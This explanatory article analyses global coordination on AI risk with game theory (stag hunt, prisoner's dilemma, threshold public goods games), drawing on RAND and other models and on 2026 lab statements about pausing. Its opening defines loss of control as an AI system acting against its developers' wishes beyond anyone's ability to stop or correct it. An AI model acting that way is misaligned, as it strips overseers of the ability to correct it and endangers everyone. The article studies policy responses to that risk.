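# Global coordination on AI risk as a stag hunt and a threshold public goods game

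## The stag hunt and the threshold public goods game

Global coordination on AI risk is the effort to get the companies and governments behind the most capable AI systems to limit dangerous development together. Developers warn of catastrophe, above all from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. Yet few are willing to slow down much on their own. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two models for this situation. In a stag hunt, every player does best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. In a threshold public goods game, everyone gets the benefit, but only if enough players contribute.

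The companies' statements during 2026 have this conditional form. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, describes AI systems taking over a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic favoured a pause, Fortune (2026) reported, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. OpenAI argued in the same week that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. On 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, which Berkowitz (2026) described as a break with years of feuding.

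Governments have been vaguer. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. His call is weaker than an offer because it leaves open what Britain would give up and on what condition.

### Two players

Take two developers, A and B; they could equally be two states. Each has two moves. To hold back is to pause, slow down or accept costly safety limits. To race is to develop as fast as possible whatever the other does. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player, with everything counted in: profit, influence, security and the chance of disaster. Four letters cover one player's payoffs: R if both hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it holds back alone. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the game looks like this (A's payoff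 comes first in each cell):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but their order can be explained in terms of AI development. A developer that races alone gains a lead, but the system it rushes out may still cause a disaster that affects everyone, including the developer, so T is good but below R. If both race, the danger is greater and neither gains a lead. A developer that holds back alone fares worst because it loses its position and remains exposed to whatever its rival builds. Anthropic has similarly argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Lawfare) without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

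A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two, joint restraint and joint racing. When both developers hold back, each gets 4, and either developer would get only 3 by switching to racing alone. When both race, each gets 2, and either developer would drop to 0 by stopping alone. Both are better off under joint restraint than under joint racing. The two mixed cells are not equilibria, because the developer holding back can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by racing, and the developer racing can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by holding back.

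A stag hunt is any game in which R is above T, P is above S, and joint restraint is better for everyone than joint racing. Economists and philosophers also call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma. A sensible player's choice depends on what they expect the other player to do, and the sizes of the payoffs determine how confident they must be in the other's restraint to choose restraint themselves.

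If T is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is A's best choice in both cases, and B's too, so they end at 2 each when they could have had 4 each. Joint racing is the only equilibrium. Assurance doesn't help, because a player who knew for certain that the other would hold back would still race.

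Chicken is the game in which T is greater than R and S is greater than P. Each player would most like to race while the other holds back, but a player who expects the other to race does better by holding back.

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long 2019), a thesis on cooperation among learning programs, distinguishes the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma by the players' motives for not cooperating. Players in a stag hunt refuse only out of fear that their partner will not cooperate, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma are moved by both fear and greed. A developer that says "We would slow down if the others did" is therefore claiming to be afraid but not greedy, which means that R is greater than T. The statement alone doesn't prove this, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say the same thing: if it keeps racing, it gets 5 when its rival holds back and only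 2 when its rival races too.

Public discussion often conflates the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Amanda Askell and her co-authors, quoted in Lawfare, called AI safety a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its interest. That description fits a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is in each player's interest whatever the others do, but it also fits a stag hunt in which each player would defect only because it expects the others to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) chooses the first game in its headline, but it also cites Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who compared a coming "intelligence explosion", a self-feeding acceleration of AI progress, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Someone who expects a runaway reaction has little reason to want to be the only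 one running it, so for that person the payoff from defecting alone (T) would be well below the payoff from mutual cooperation (R). How real developers and states rank these payoffs is disputed, and they may not all rank them the same way.

### Many players

Frontier AI has more than two developers, and a disaster might be avoidable even if some of them raced on. Let there be n players, and suppose that at least k of them must hold back for disaster to be avoided. The number k is the participation threshold. Write b for what avoiding the disaster is worth to each player and c for what holding back costs, with b greater than c. Everyone enjoys b if the threshold is met, including those who raced; only those who hold back pay c. One player's payoffs then depend on how many of the others hold back:

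| Others who hold back | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than k − 1 | −c | 0 |
| Exactly k − 1 | b − c | 0 |
| k or more | b − c | b |

Holding back leaves the player better off only in the middle row, where the player is pivotal, meaning that its own choice decides whether the threshold is met. In the top row its sacrifice is wasted because too few others hold back, and in the bottom row it is unnecessary because enough others already have.

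With two players and k = 2, this is the stag hunt. If the other player holds back, the player is pivotal and gets b − c by holding back and 0 by racing. If the other races, the player gets −c by holding back and 0 by racing. So R is greater than T, and P is greater than S. Setting b = 4 and c = 2, and adding 2 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, gives R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, as in the matrix. T is 2 here because a lone racer gains nothing from its rival's restraint, and 3 in the matrix, which adds one point for the lead. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts both versions as stag hunts. In *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), the basic game gives an uncooperative player the same payoff whatever the other does, and a variant gives that player slightly more if the other cooperates.

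With two players and k = 1, the same table describes a game of chicken. One developer's restraint is enough to prevent disaster. Each would rather the other held back, but would hold back itself if the other did not.

"Nobody holds back" is an equilibrium whenever k is 2 or more. If all the others race, a player that holds back brings the count only to 1, which is below the threshold, so it loses c and gains nothing, however large b is. Developers who all regard the disaster as unbearable can therefore still be stuck in a race if none of them can prevent it alone.

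When k is smaller than n, developers are also tempted to leave the restraint to others, a difficulty the two-player stag hunt lacks. Suppose three of five developers must hold back. If exactly three do so, nobody wants to change, because each of the three is needed to prevent the disaster and the two racers are safe without holding back. If four hold back, any one of them can return to racing without causing the disaster, and gains c by doing so. Any three of the five can be the ones who hold back, which gives ten equilibria, and every developer prefers those in which it races. The game therefore combines the temptation to leave the work to others with the fear that too few will join. When every developer is needed (k = n), only the fear remains.

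The table makes two simplifications. First, it counts the players who contribute. In other threshold public goods games, the total contribution has to reach a target, so two developers that each slow down by half might count as much as one that stops. Second, it treats disaster as certain if the threshold is missed. If missing it exposes everyone to a probable loss instead, the game is a collective-risk dilemma, and b is the loss multiplied by how much the players' restraint reduces its probability. That is closer to AI, where nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is.

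Much of the argument over the July employees' statement was in effect about k. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini objected, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" He was assuming that restraint in one country falls short of the threshold. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the opposite objection, that the companies "could just stop". That is good advice for a single company only if k is 1, but it is good advice for the leading American companies together if there are enough of them to reach k. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to think that there might be, at least for a while. Chinese labs follow closely behind American ones and learn from their models, so an American slowdown would also slow Chinese progress somewhat, with or without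 an agreement.

### What it means to hold back

Holding back is a single move in the models, but in practice it covers a range of measures that differ widely in how much they burden those who adopt them and how much they improve others' safety.

A company can limit the computing power it puts into new models, limit its use of AI to automate AI research, or postpone a training run. Anthropic announced a postponement on 30 November 2026. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it delayed the pre-training of its next flagship model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. It also moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, but continued smaller experiments. Anthropic acted without waiting for others, which need not contradict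 the condition it set in June. A delay of a few weeks sacrifices far less than an open-ended stop, so a company can be willing to delay alone but unwilling to stop alone.

A company can also finish a model and delay its release. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, since a delayed release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the lab. Whether it counts as holding back depends on the disaster in question. A delay helps if the danger is criminals misusing a public model, but does little if the danger is losing control of a model inside the company that built it.

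A state holds back by law or by treaty. Ya Libnan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the United States require risk assessments and independent audits and give the government power to block a training run or a release. He also proposed a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to build the next one. Such a law, if enforced, would constrain every developer in the country at once. The game among companies would largely give way to a game among states, with fewer players and higher stakes.

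Pacing, meaning developing AI no faster than safety work advances, also differs from a full pause. Amodei supports pacing but rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume only if talks fail and China's leadership seems determined to race regardless, and even then as slowly as possible without losing. A stag hunt player willing to take the first risk would act this way.

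### Two thresholds

The participation threshold is a number or share of players. It is easy to confuse with the danger threshold, a level of AI capability, relative to safety, beyond which catastrophe becomes possible. Anthropic's June condition that several labs in several countries take part concerns the participation threshold, though Anthropic gave no number. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI addressed the danger threshold on 30 November, when they argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for labs to prove their safeguards before they go further.

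Both thresholds appear in a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). In it, lawmakers called on all frontier labs to agree on a common pace, which sets k equal to n, at least among the labs. They wanted the agreement to last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability, which is a condition on the danger threshold.

Even if every developer signed an agreement, it would not prevent the disaster if the pace it permitted were still too fast. Or an agreement might fail while capabilities stall for technical reasons, and nobody would reach the danger threshold. The number of developers who have to hold back depends partly on where that threshold lies. Better safety methods raise the level of capability that developers can reach without risking catastrophe, and so may reduce that number. If the threshold is so low that even a small, poorly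 funded lab can cross it, almost every developer has to hold back.

### From Rousseau's hunters to AI

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in the second part of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). In his account, early humans hunting a deer each knew that they had to stay at their posts, but if a hare came within reach of one of them, he chased it and cared little that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau attributed this to a lack of foresight. The hunters in the modern game understand what is at stake but may still chase the hare because they doubt one another. As Skyrms notes, Rousseau did not say how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, or how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays; the matrix specifies both.

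Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who pulls alone wastes his effort. Hume also wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, since each sees that the project fails if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand could hardly agree. In the terms used above, raising n while keeping k equal to n makes cooperation harder, because each added hunter is another person the others must trust. The economist Amartya Sen introduced the name "assurance game" in 1967.

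The political scientist Robert Jervis brought the stag hunt into the study of arms races. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) ranks the outcomes for a state from best to worst as mutual disarmament (R), being armed while others are not (T), an arms race (P), and being disarmed while others are armed (S). In his version, one defector ruins the hunt for everyone else. Under this ranking, cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side grows more confident in the other. Jervis also printed a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Without R, a cautious planner compares only P with S and chooses to race because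 P ranks higher.

Jervis thought states face three difficulties that hunters do not. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors. A state may seek control beyond its borders merely to secure its supplies. And many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. A later article, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, went further, arguing that neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma is usually an adequate model of international conflict, and that scholars needed better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. The objection applies to AI as well, because a four-cell matrix leaves out inspectors, penalties, and any chance to react when a rival cheats.

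Philosophers long focused mostly on the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms argued in his 2001 address, and then in his book *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2003), that the stag hunt is the better model of the social contract, because the problem arises only if both the state of nature and the reformed society are stable. He also showed that a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt if the players expect to repeat it.

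A 2018 prize essay on coordination between the United States and China applied the game to AI. It computed each state's payoff as the expected benefit of AI minus the expected harm, and worked out which values produce a prisoner's dilemma, chicken, a stag hunt, or deadlock, a game in which both sides prefer racing. It concluded that stag hunts are likely when the expected harm is much larger than the expected benefit. Its numerical example, however, is not a stag hunt. For one of the two states the payoffs are R = 0.19, T = −4.81, S = −4.91 and P = −10.1. Since S is greater than P, that state does better by holding back even if its rival races, and the same is true of the other state. Joint racing is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither side needs any assurance from the other. Fear of catastrophe produces a stag hunt only if it is strong enough to push T below R, but not so strong that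 a state would rather be the only one to stop than join a race.

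## Whether the AI race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if a developer or state would still race when certain that its rivals would hold back (T > R), and a stag hunt if it would not. In a stag hunt, policy only needs to assure players that the others will hold back, while in a prisoner's dilemma it must also change their payoffs through penalties or rewards.

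Developers' behavior cannot settle which game they are in, because joint racing is an equilibrium in both. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) concedes that the people involved say they are racing and are moving fast, but denies that this is clearly good for them, even selfishly. The dispute is therefore about payoffs, specifically how much a developer can expect to gain by racing alone and how much it gives up by breaking a joint restraint that would otherwise have held.

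### Small cuts in safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offered the first formal model of a race to build powerful AI. Each competing team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival wins safely. A team with full enmity gets 0 when a rival wins safely, so it is indifferent between that outcome and a disaster.

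If two equally capable teams with full enmity are both fully safe, each has an even chance of winning, so R is 0.5. A team that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99 wins for certain but runs a 1 per cent risk of disaster, so T is 0.99. The other team then gains by lowering its own level slightly further, and the two undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. If one team is ahead and both know by how much, the leader can keep its safety level as high as its lead divided by its rival's enmity. Above that level, the rival would gain by undercutting it. A lead of 0.3 over a rival with full enmity allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

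According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also increases when teams know about one another's progress, which the abstract calls surprising. Teams that know they are evenly matched have the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

T exceeds R here because of two assumptions. The first is that disaster is never worse than defeat by a hated rival. The second is that teams can cut safety in steps so small that the added risk is negligible compared with the advantage. Anyone who thinks the AI race is a stag hunt has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

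### A prize too dangerous to win

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. It starts from the premises of those who want the United States to race, and argues that if they are true, racing is a mistake. The first premise is that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

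The first danger they see is war. For the advantage to be decisive, ASI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project succeeded. A state could race without this risk only if its rivals did not grasp what ASI means, did not know about the project, or expected to win themselves. In the first case, there would be no race to win. Secrecy would be hard to keep, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union and an ASI project would be visible in its energy use and supply chains. If rivals expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time or resources for safety.

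Loss of control is also more likely under these premises. A lead becomes decisive only if capabilities improve too fast for others to catch up, and at that pace researchers have little time to develop new methods of control. Loss of control would also be more damaging, because the system could overwhelm any army, including its owner's.

The few people who controlled an ASI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their state would have over other states. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy from China could therefore end liberal democracy in the United States.

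Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt, and illustrate it with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their table seems to print the payoffs in the two mixed cells in reverse order, but their text makes the intended ranking clear.) They chose the gap between 10 and 2 as an illustration and did not derive it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they show only that T is lower than advocates of racing suppose. Whether T is lower than R depends on how large the dangers are.

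In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of ASI if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States abstains. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, so it builds. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement to lower the chance that China builds ASI, and in their example any chance below 10 per cent would be enough for the United States to abstain. But the example gives no value to winning itself. If the United States also wanted the wealth and influence that ASI might bring, it could prefer to build even when sure that China would not, and an agreement would then have to do more than reassure it. The argument about concentrated power has a similar weakness. The prospect of concentrated power lowers T for citizens, but the leaders who decide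 whether to race may be the people who would gain that power.

### The prize against the shared cost

A report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, turns this question of amounts into a formula. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives F. The other receives a smaller but still positive amount, L, because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that holds back while the other races has a smaller chance, x. If either races, both pay a shared cost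 K, the expected damage from misuse, war or loss of control. The four payoffs are:

- R = (F + L)/2
- T = (1 − x)F + xL − K
- P = (F + L)/2 − K
- S = xF + (1 − x)L − K

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)(F − L) − K. The first term is a country's average gain from racing against a rival that holds back. It equals the country's extra chance of being first multiplied by the difference in payoff between being first and being second. If that gain is larger than K, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

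Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 25 per cent chance of being first. The gain from racing alone is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the shared cost is 1, T is 7 and R is 6, so each country races. If the shared cost is 3, T falls to 5 while R stays at 6, so joint restraint is stable. Since x cannot be less than 0, the gain can never exceed half the difference between F and L, and a shared cost above that amount always produces a stag hunt, however much speed helps.

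Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues do not claim that the race is always a prisoner's dilemma. They put no values on F, L, x or K, and they say the outcome depends on whether the United States and China come to agree that the dangers outweigh the first-mover advantage. They also assume that K does not depend on how many countries race. A single racer therefore creates the full danger, so a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of being first without making anyone safer, and P is always above S. If a second racer added enough to the danger, S could exceed P, and a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

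In a second version, the countries choose in successive rounds until AGI arrives, and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Those returns can make joint restraint unstable even when the payoffs from AGI alone would make the game a stag hunt. Suppose that R exceeds T by 1 when only AGI counts, and that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable only if racing alone earns less than about 0.11 more per round than joint restraint. A country that fears AGI could therefore still race for the revenue it would earn before AGI arrives. If countries can instead punish a defector by racing for ever afterwards, joint restraint can hold, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and that joint restraint earns more in the meantime than joint racing.

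*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play, destabilising "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes strengthened the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation could emerge only when Root added existential risks that accumulate over time. These risks play the same role in his model as a large K does in the earlier one.

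### When one state is ahead

In RAND's first model the two countries are equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state, the frontrunner, to be ahead of the other, the laggard. Their paper has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its appendix gives the whole model, however, so anyone can check the results. It has five quantities:

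- Δ is the capability gap between the two states, with 0 for parity.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled ASI, in units of a safe win. Both states pay it, whoever built the system.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead counts.
- s is the safety level. Holding back means s = 1, with no risk at all. Racing means s = 0.85, so a racer that wins loses control of its ASI 15 per cent of the time.

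If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If only one state races, it multiplies its odds of winning by exp(g), where g = (1 − s)/σ is the speed it gains by neglecting safety. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, g is 1.5, so if the two states are level (Δ = 0), racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

Each state has two thresholds. Write m for its chance of losing when both make the same choice. It holds back in response to a rival that holds back if

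C > W × m × (1 − exp(−g))/(1 − s) − 1,

and it holds back even against a rival that races if

C > s × W × m × (exp(g) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

The first condition compares T with R. The term m × (1 − exp(−g)) is the share of a lone racer's victories that it owes to having raced. At parity, with σ = 0.1, this is about 39 per cent. Against that gain the racer must set a 15 per cent chance that its victory turns into a catastrophe, which costs it the prize as well as C. With W = 1, racing alone is not worth it if 0.15 × (1 + C) exceeds 0.39, which happens once C is above about 1.59. The second condition compares P with S in the same way and gives about 8.86. Payoffs at three values of C show how the game changes:

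| C | R | T | P | S | Game at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both hold back, whatever the other does |

Roussel and colleagues use thresholds to separate regions they call "worlds". In the Preemption world, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. The Trust world is the stag hunt. In the Safe Harmony world, both states hold back without needing assurance that the other will.

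Their remaining world, Subversion, in which the frontrunner holds back and the laggard races, requires one state to have a lead. A frontrunner is likely to win even if it takes precautions, so it has little to gain from racing, while a laggard will probably lose unless it cuts corners. With a lead of 0.1, the frontrunner wins 73 per cent of even contests, and its two thresholds fall to about 0.39 and 4.31, while the laggard's rise to about 2.79 and 13.42. Joint restraint is stable only if C is above 2.79, because below that the laggard would race. Joint racing is stable only if C is below 4.31, because above that the frontrunner would stop alone. The game is therefore a stag hunt only between those two values, and this range disappears at a lead of about 0.134. With a lead of 0.2, Subversion occurs for any C between about 1.35 and 3.56.

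The other two quantities shift the range as well:

| Setting (s = 0.85) | Stag hunt when C is between |
|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 and 8.86 |
| Lead of 0.1, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 2.79 and 4.31 |
| Parity, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 and 5.91 |
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 and 2.16 |

In every row, only joint racing is stable when the cost of catastrophe is below the range, and only joint restraint is stable when it is above. A smaller prize or greater uncertainty (σ) makes restraint stable at a lower cost of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all, but in their formula one of the two states always wins, so a larger σ means that the winner depends more on luck.

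The threshold of 1.59 depends on the size of the step from holding back to racing. It is low enough that anyone who thinks human extinction is more than twice as bad as victory is good has passed it. Roussel and colleagues let a state choose only between no risk and a 15 per cent risk, on the ground that governments make coarse decisions. If a state could take a 1 per cent risk for a correspondingly small gain in speed, the same formula would put the threshold at about 3.76, and for still smaller risks it approaches 4. Between 1.59 and 4, joint restraint at parity holds only because neither state can reduce its precautions slightly, which is the undercutting that Armstrong and colleagues described. An agreement to stop a large and visible activity is less exposed to undercutting than an agreement to be careful, because a small lapse in care brings a small advantage at very little risk.

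The upper threshold is also suspect. In this model, a state that holds back alone at parity still wins 18 per cent of the time, and the outcome is then safe. That chance makes holding back alone worthwhile when C is above 8.86. If holding back meant stopping, the state could not win, so its restraint could not prevent the catastrophe. There would then be no upper threshold, and the game would be a stag hunt at every value of C above the lower threshold, as in RAND's first model. The lower threshold would rise to 2.33, because a lone racer would be certain to win.

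### No race or a slower one

In the models of Abraham and Roussel, somebody still builds the AI when both sides hold back, so joint restraint is a slower, safer race with a winner and a loser. The comparison between T (the payoff for racing while the other side holds back) and R (the payoff when both hold back) is different under an agreement that nobody builds it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the discussion forum LessWrong, works out this second case. If nobody builds ASI, nothing changes and each side gets 0. If one side builds it, that side either wins and dominates the other, or loses control, which dooms both. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Building alone is worth the same as nobody building (T equals R) when the probability of doom equals the value of winning divided by the sum of the value of winning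 and the badness of doom. Someone who thinks doom is as bad as winning is good is therefore in a stag hunt only if doom is more than 50 per cent likely. The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay replies to two advocates of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable because each side would have an incentive to break out and would fear that others would do so. The incentive depends on how T compares with R, but the fear would also be present in a stag hunt. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but for those who fear AI, building AGI is the same act as firing it, and a side that has held back cannot retaliate. He concluded that deterrence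 fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that Ash's argument is about how bad it is to lose, which lowers S. Even a very low S cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on T and R, and neither includes defeat when joint restraint means that nobody builds. But a lower S does mean that each side needs more confidence in the other before it will hold back.

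Ash's argument is stronger if the race is slower. Each side can still lose after holding back, so racing alone also helps protect it against defeat. In the RAND example, suppose the payoff for coming second falls from 2 to -6. The gain from racing alone then doubles from 2 to 4, which exceeds a shared harm of 3, so the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether a ban or an agreement to race slowly and safely is easier to keep depends on how good or bad AI is for the side that loses the race. If winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −2, an even chance of winning a safe race is worth 4 to each side, while a ban is worth 0, so each side has more to lose by cheating on the agreement to race safely. If losing is worth −30, the same even chance is worth −10, and both sides would do better under a ban.

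Joint restraint also depends on a slower race being safe. Roussel and colleagues assume that holding back removes all risk. If it left a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 15 per cent for racing, the threshold for joint restraint at parity would rise from 1.59 to about 6.0, with the speed advantage unchanged. The threshold rises because a state gives up the same chance of winning but reduces the risk by only a third as much.

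Readers of the essay also objected that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad. One reader suggested that a leader who expects superintelligence to abolish ageing may see rapid development as the difference between dying and living almost for ever. The author doubted that people in government reason this way but thought that the heads of AI companies might. If winning is twice as good as doom is bad, doom has to be more than 67 per cent likely before restraint is stable.

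When the chance of doom is low, both sides may also prefer racing to restraint. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for winning, −2 for losing and −90 for doom. If the chance of doom is below about 4 per cent, both sides prefer joint racing to a ban, a game known as deadlock. Between 4 and 10 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent in a stag hunt. So if both sides slowly learned that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, they would pass through a period in which they both wanted a ban but each had an incentive to break it.

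The essay also assumes that the first superintelligence prevents any later one from doing harm. If the loser's AI could still cause a disaster, a second racer would add to the danger, and a player might do better to hold back even if the other raced.

### Players who see different risks

All of these thresholds concern what players believe. A leader who thinks that engineers will control whatever they build sees little danger in T, whatever the true odds. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog essay, therefore treats the prisoner's dilemma as lasting only as long as both players believe they can race and win. If racing makes it harder to keep control of the AI, the prize for racing alone is worth less than it looks, and the payoffs move towards those of a stag hunt. According to the essay, this change happens automatically in a fishery, but in AI it depends on evidence and persuasion.

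The most important belief in the Roussel model is the 15 per cent risk of racing, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome from advanced AI. An older survey put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent, and median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 per cent. These opinions are about AI in general and do not measure how much more dangerous a race is than a cautious programme, which the comparison between T and R requires.

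Suppose a sceptic accepts the rest of the model, including the speed gained by racing, but puts the risk at 5 per cent. The sceptic would hold back alongside a restrained rival only if C were above about 6.8. At a risk of 1 per cent, C would have to be above about 38. Few governments have published such estimates, so nobody can look up whether they are above or below the threshold.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards the line. Their evidence includes the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures; a poll that year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction; and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States then founded. This suggests growing concern in the West, but it is weak evidence about how leaders judge C or s, because a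 government can found an institute at little cost while its companies go on racing. It also includes nothing specific about how Chinese leaders view the risk, although a moratorium would depend on them as much as on Americans.

The two sides may perceive different levels of danger, in which case they may not be playing the same game. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one assessment of the benefits and risks, and they suggest that future models include differing perceptions. In the Roussel model at parity, with C = 3, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that believes racing carries a 15 per cent risk would join a restraint it could rely on. If the other state believes the risk is 5 per cent, it races whatever the first one does. The first state expects this and races too, out of fear rather than greed, because C is far below the 8.86 at which it would hold back alone.

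A capability gap can have the same effect even if the two states agree about every risk. With a lead of 0.1 and C = 2, the frontrunner would hold back if it could trust the laggard, but the laggard would race even if it could trust the frontrunner, so verification would confirm the frontrunner's fears. Changing the outcome would require making racing less attractive to the laggard, for instance by promising it a share of the benefits (a smaller W) or by convincing it that the danger is greater than it thinks.

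## Why players who prefer joint restraint may still race

The AI race can continue even if it is a stag hunt, because no developer can be sure that its rivals will hold back. In some stag hunts, a developer needs so much confidence in its rivals' restraint that it does better to race even if it thinks they will probably hold back.

### The tipping belief

Let p be the probability that developer A assigns to B holding back. If A holds back, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If it races, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Holding back is the better choice when

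p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is what A gains by holding back alongside a restrained rival, and P − S is what it loses by holding back alone. The two sides are equal when

p* = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

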